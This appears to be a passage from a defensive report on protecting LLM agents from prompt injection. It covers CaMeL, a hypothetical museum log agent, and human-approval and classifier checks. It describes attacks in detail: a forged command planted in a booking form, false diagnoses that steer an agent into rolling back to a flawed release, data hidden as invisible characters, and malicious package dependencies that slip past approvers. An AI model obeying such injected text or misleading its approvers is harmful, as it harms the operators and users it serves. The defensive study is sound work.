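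An injection in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but it can't change the program or remove the record of where the address came from. The records can also specify who may read a value, so a policy could let only the school and the museum's staff receive the visit details.

None of this requires CaMeL to detect an attack. The fourth step would mark the address as untrusted even if the email were legitimate. The attacker's wording therefore matters much less than it does with a filter, although an attacker could still look for gaps in the policies.

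### What CaMeL achieved and what it costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo tests, with comparable performance on the tasks. However, CaMeL's plan stays the same throughout a task, and AgentDojo rarely tests this limitation. Xiang and colleagues report that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. An agent that repairs servers would probably need to do so far more often.

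Smaller models may lose much more of their ability to complete tasks. *CapLite* (2026) describes a related defence for small models, which adds checks on the contents of each planned tool call but doesn't ask the model to write a program. Agents using it completed only 25.6 percent of tasks even without an attack. The component that provides the security caused part of the loss.

CaMeL also needs people to write and update its policies, which its developers acknowledge is a burden. A museum might manage a list of school contacts, but a large company would need rules for hundreds of tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that researchers judge the drawbacks of such defences mainly by the share of tasks completed. That measure leaves out the work of writing policies.

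The interpreter could contain mistakes. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which the models already know well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this form keeps some troublesome features, such as errors that change which line runs next, and suggests using a language designed for security instead.

Tracking can also mark too much data as untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, consider an agent whose software condenses a long conversation into a summary. If the summary gets the lowest trust level of anything in it, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted, including the user's own requests. A system with strict policies would then have to block or query nearly everything. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately.

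A system can also make the opposite mistake and trust text from outside. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that if an attacker tricks a user into pasting in hostile text, that text is wrongly labeled as trusted from the start. The same would be true of Tenable's planted searches.

False data can do harm within a permitted plan, even when the labels are correct and the policy is sound. In the museum's example, the email could make the quarantined model return the address of a different school on the contact list. The program and the policy would both allow the message, and the wrong school would learn about Oakfield's visit. If the user had asked only for a summary of the email, an injection could make the summary false without changing any step of the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that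 screens CVs. A strict format can limit the quarantined model's output to a number of years of experience, but an injection in the CV can still cause the model to give the wrong number.

### Redesigning the museum's log agent

The museum's log assistant only reads and explains records. If the museum also wanted it to repair faults, a hypothetical design could use some of the patterns above.

By default, the agent's account can read the logs, the release history and the state of the booking server, but cannot change them. The agent has no shell and no outside connections, and its answers contain no images or working links. The museum enforces these limits through permissions because written instructions might not restrain the agent. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for agents in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the software. They also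 cite tests in which programs that condensed long conversations kept, on average, only 17 percent of the user's constraints, so an order not to change anything could be lost.

When the agent fetches a record, ordinary code separates the text that outsiders wrote from the rest. The main model gets the time and type of the error, with a placeholder in place of the outsiders' text, much as in AIOpsShield. A second model without tools can read that text, but it can only answer by choosing a likely cause from a list, such as bad input, a full database, a faulty new release or "unknown".

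When the record arrives, the code also labels the text with its source, "public booking form". It ignores any source named in the text itself, because an attacker could have written it. In a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

The agent can propose three changes: restarting the booking service, going back to the previous release of the booking software, or closing the booking form for an hour. None of them accepts free text. A separate program holds the permission to make changes, and it acts only after an engineer approves the specific change. Each approval works once, and the program records it where the agent can't edit it.

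The agent can still read the logs in any order, since the steps of debugging are hard to plan in advance, but nothing it reads can add a fourth change to the list. In Meta's terms, the agent has properties A and B, and it gets C only through an engineer.

### A forged command

A stranger types a command into the box for the number of pupils and describes it as the official fix for booking errors. The command would install the stranger's program. The server rejects the entry and logs it. An engineer later asks the agent to find and fix the fault.

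The main model's input shows that the public form sent an invalid value but doesn't include the command. The second model reads the command and may be misled by it, but can only choose a cause from its list. These limits should be enough to stop the attack. If a mistake in the code let the command reach the main model anyway, the agent would have no shell to run it in, and the program that makes changes would refuse all but the three listed.

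The command can still run if the engineer opens the original record, believes the stranger's description and enters the command by hand. The agent's design can't prevent this, but the text would be marked as coming from the public form, and the museum's own agent would not have recommended the command.

### A false diagnosis

Now suppose the stranger wants the museum to go back to the previous release because that release has a known security flaw. The stranger sends several hundred invalid bookings, each with a note saying the form has been broken since yesterday's update. Like AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses, the notes contain no instructions for the agent.

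The main model receives several hundred real errors that began after the update. The second model reads the notes and chooses "a faulty new release" from its list. Limiting it to listed answers doesn't prevent this mistake, just as fixed choices didn't stop false claims from misleading the security analyst tested by Pandey and Bhujang. The agent then proposes going back to the previous release, which is one of its three permitted changes. Every step has followed the rules, so only the engineer can stop the attack.

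The record of sources gives the engineer a better chance of spotting the attack, because the approval request can show that the only evidence against the new release is text from the public form. The museum could also require evidence that outsiders can't tamper with, such as a test booking made by its own software. If the test booking works, the new release probably isn't broken. A further rule could forbid going back to any release with a known flaw.

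Each of these checks deals with one false diagnosis, and an attacker could look for another. The attacker might not need the notes, since a burst of errors just after an update could suggest the same cause to a model or a tired engineer.

### How well people check

Asking people to approve actions limits harm only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

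Fatigue made this worse, with testers refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The museum's agent needs approval only for changes, so it would ask far less often. That should help, but even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they risked less than an engineer working on their own company's server. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Still, the company's figures from real use suggest that people often approve requests out of habit. Users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests in Claude Code, but they reject 39 percent of Claude's plans.

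That contrast may be a reason to ask people to approve a whole repair instead of every command in it. It's only a hint, since people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they think it's unsafe.

An attacker can also make a harmful action hard to recognise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could use innocent-looking commands or hide stolen data in an email as invisible characters. A hijacked coding agent could add a line of code that needs a malicious package, rather than ask to install the package. The program then fails to run, and the developer may install the package to fix it.

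The approval message can also mislead if the agent writes it, because the attacker's text may influence the agent's explanation as well as its proposal. Pandey and Bhujang's model often left an attack out of its summaries, and an approval message could likewise leave out the one detail that matters. Nobody seems to have measured how often this fools people. In the museum's design, ordinary code should therefore write the message from the records, giving the exact change, the evidence and where each piece came from. Any explanation by the agent should appear separately.

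Anthropic's auto mode reviews each action with a classifier, which doesn't get tired as a person does. It blocked 89 percent of the commands shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

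Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any version could stop a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a second, malicious package to fetch files before running the tests. Both steps look like routine work, and the museum's false diagnosis is hard to stop for the same reason.

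Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. The museum should probably check every proposed change automatically, then send only a few to an engineer, who would have time to read them.

### What researchers have tested

The museum's agent is invented, and researchers mostly test similar designs on benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one of the best results in *AgentSentry*. Each time a tool returns outside text, AgentSentry reruns the agent's next step with different versions of the text, without carrying out any action. If the agent's choice seems to depend on an instruction in the text, AgentSentry removes the instruction, keeps the useful facts and lets the agent continue.

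With AgentSentry, no attacks succeeded in AgentDojo tests of three models and three kinds of attack, and the agents completed 76.1 percent of the user's tasks while under attack. AgentSentry raised false alarms in about 2 to 5 percent of harmless cases. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on OpenClaw, an agent that people use, as an engineering case study. But AgentSentry has to identify the harmful influence before it can remove it, so it doesn't offer the same kind of protection as a fixed plan or a missing permission.

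After an attack, the museum would need a record of how text moved through the agent. Shah and Kathrotia's software keeps such a record, logging each time text enters the context window, goes into memory or leads to an action. In 240 multi-step runs with deliberately planted faults, it caught problems that ordinary logs of tool calls missed. Investigators could use this kind of record to trace a bad repair back to a note in the booking form. Because the faults were planted, the test doesn't show how well the software would work against an attacker trying to avoid it.

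The main gap is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* finds no standard, independent test of this kind for defences that control an agent's actions, although a few developers have tried adaptive attacks on their own systems. Researchers haven't agreed on what adapting should mean for these defences. Attackers can't change a fixed rule through persuasion, but they can try to get the model to choose a harmful action that the rule allows.
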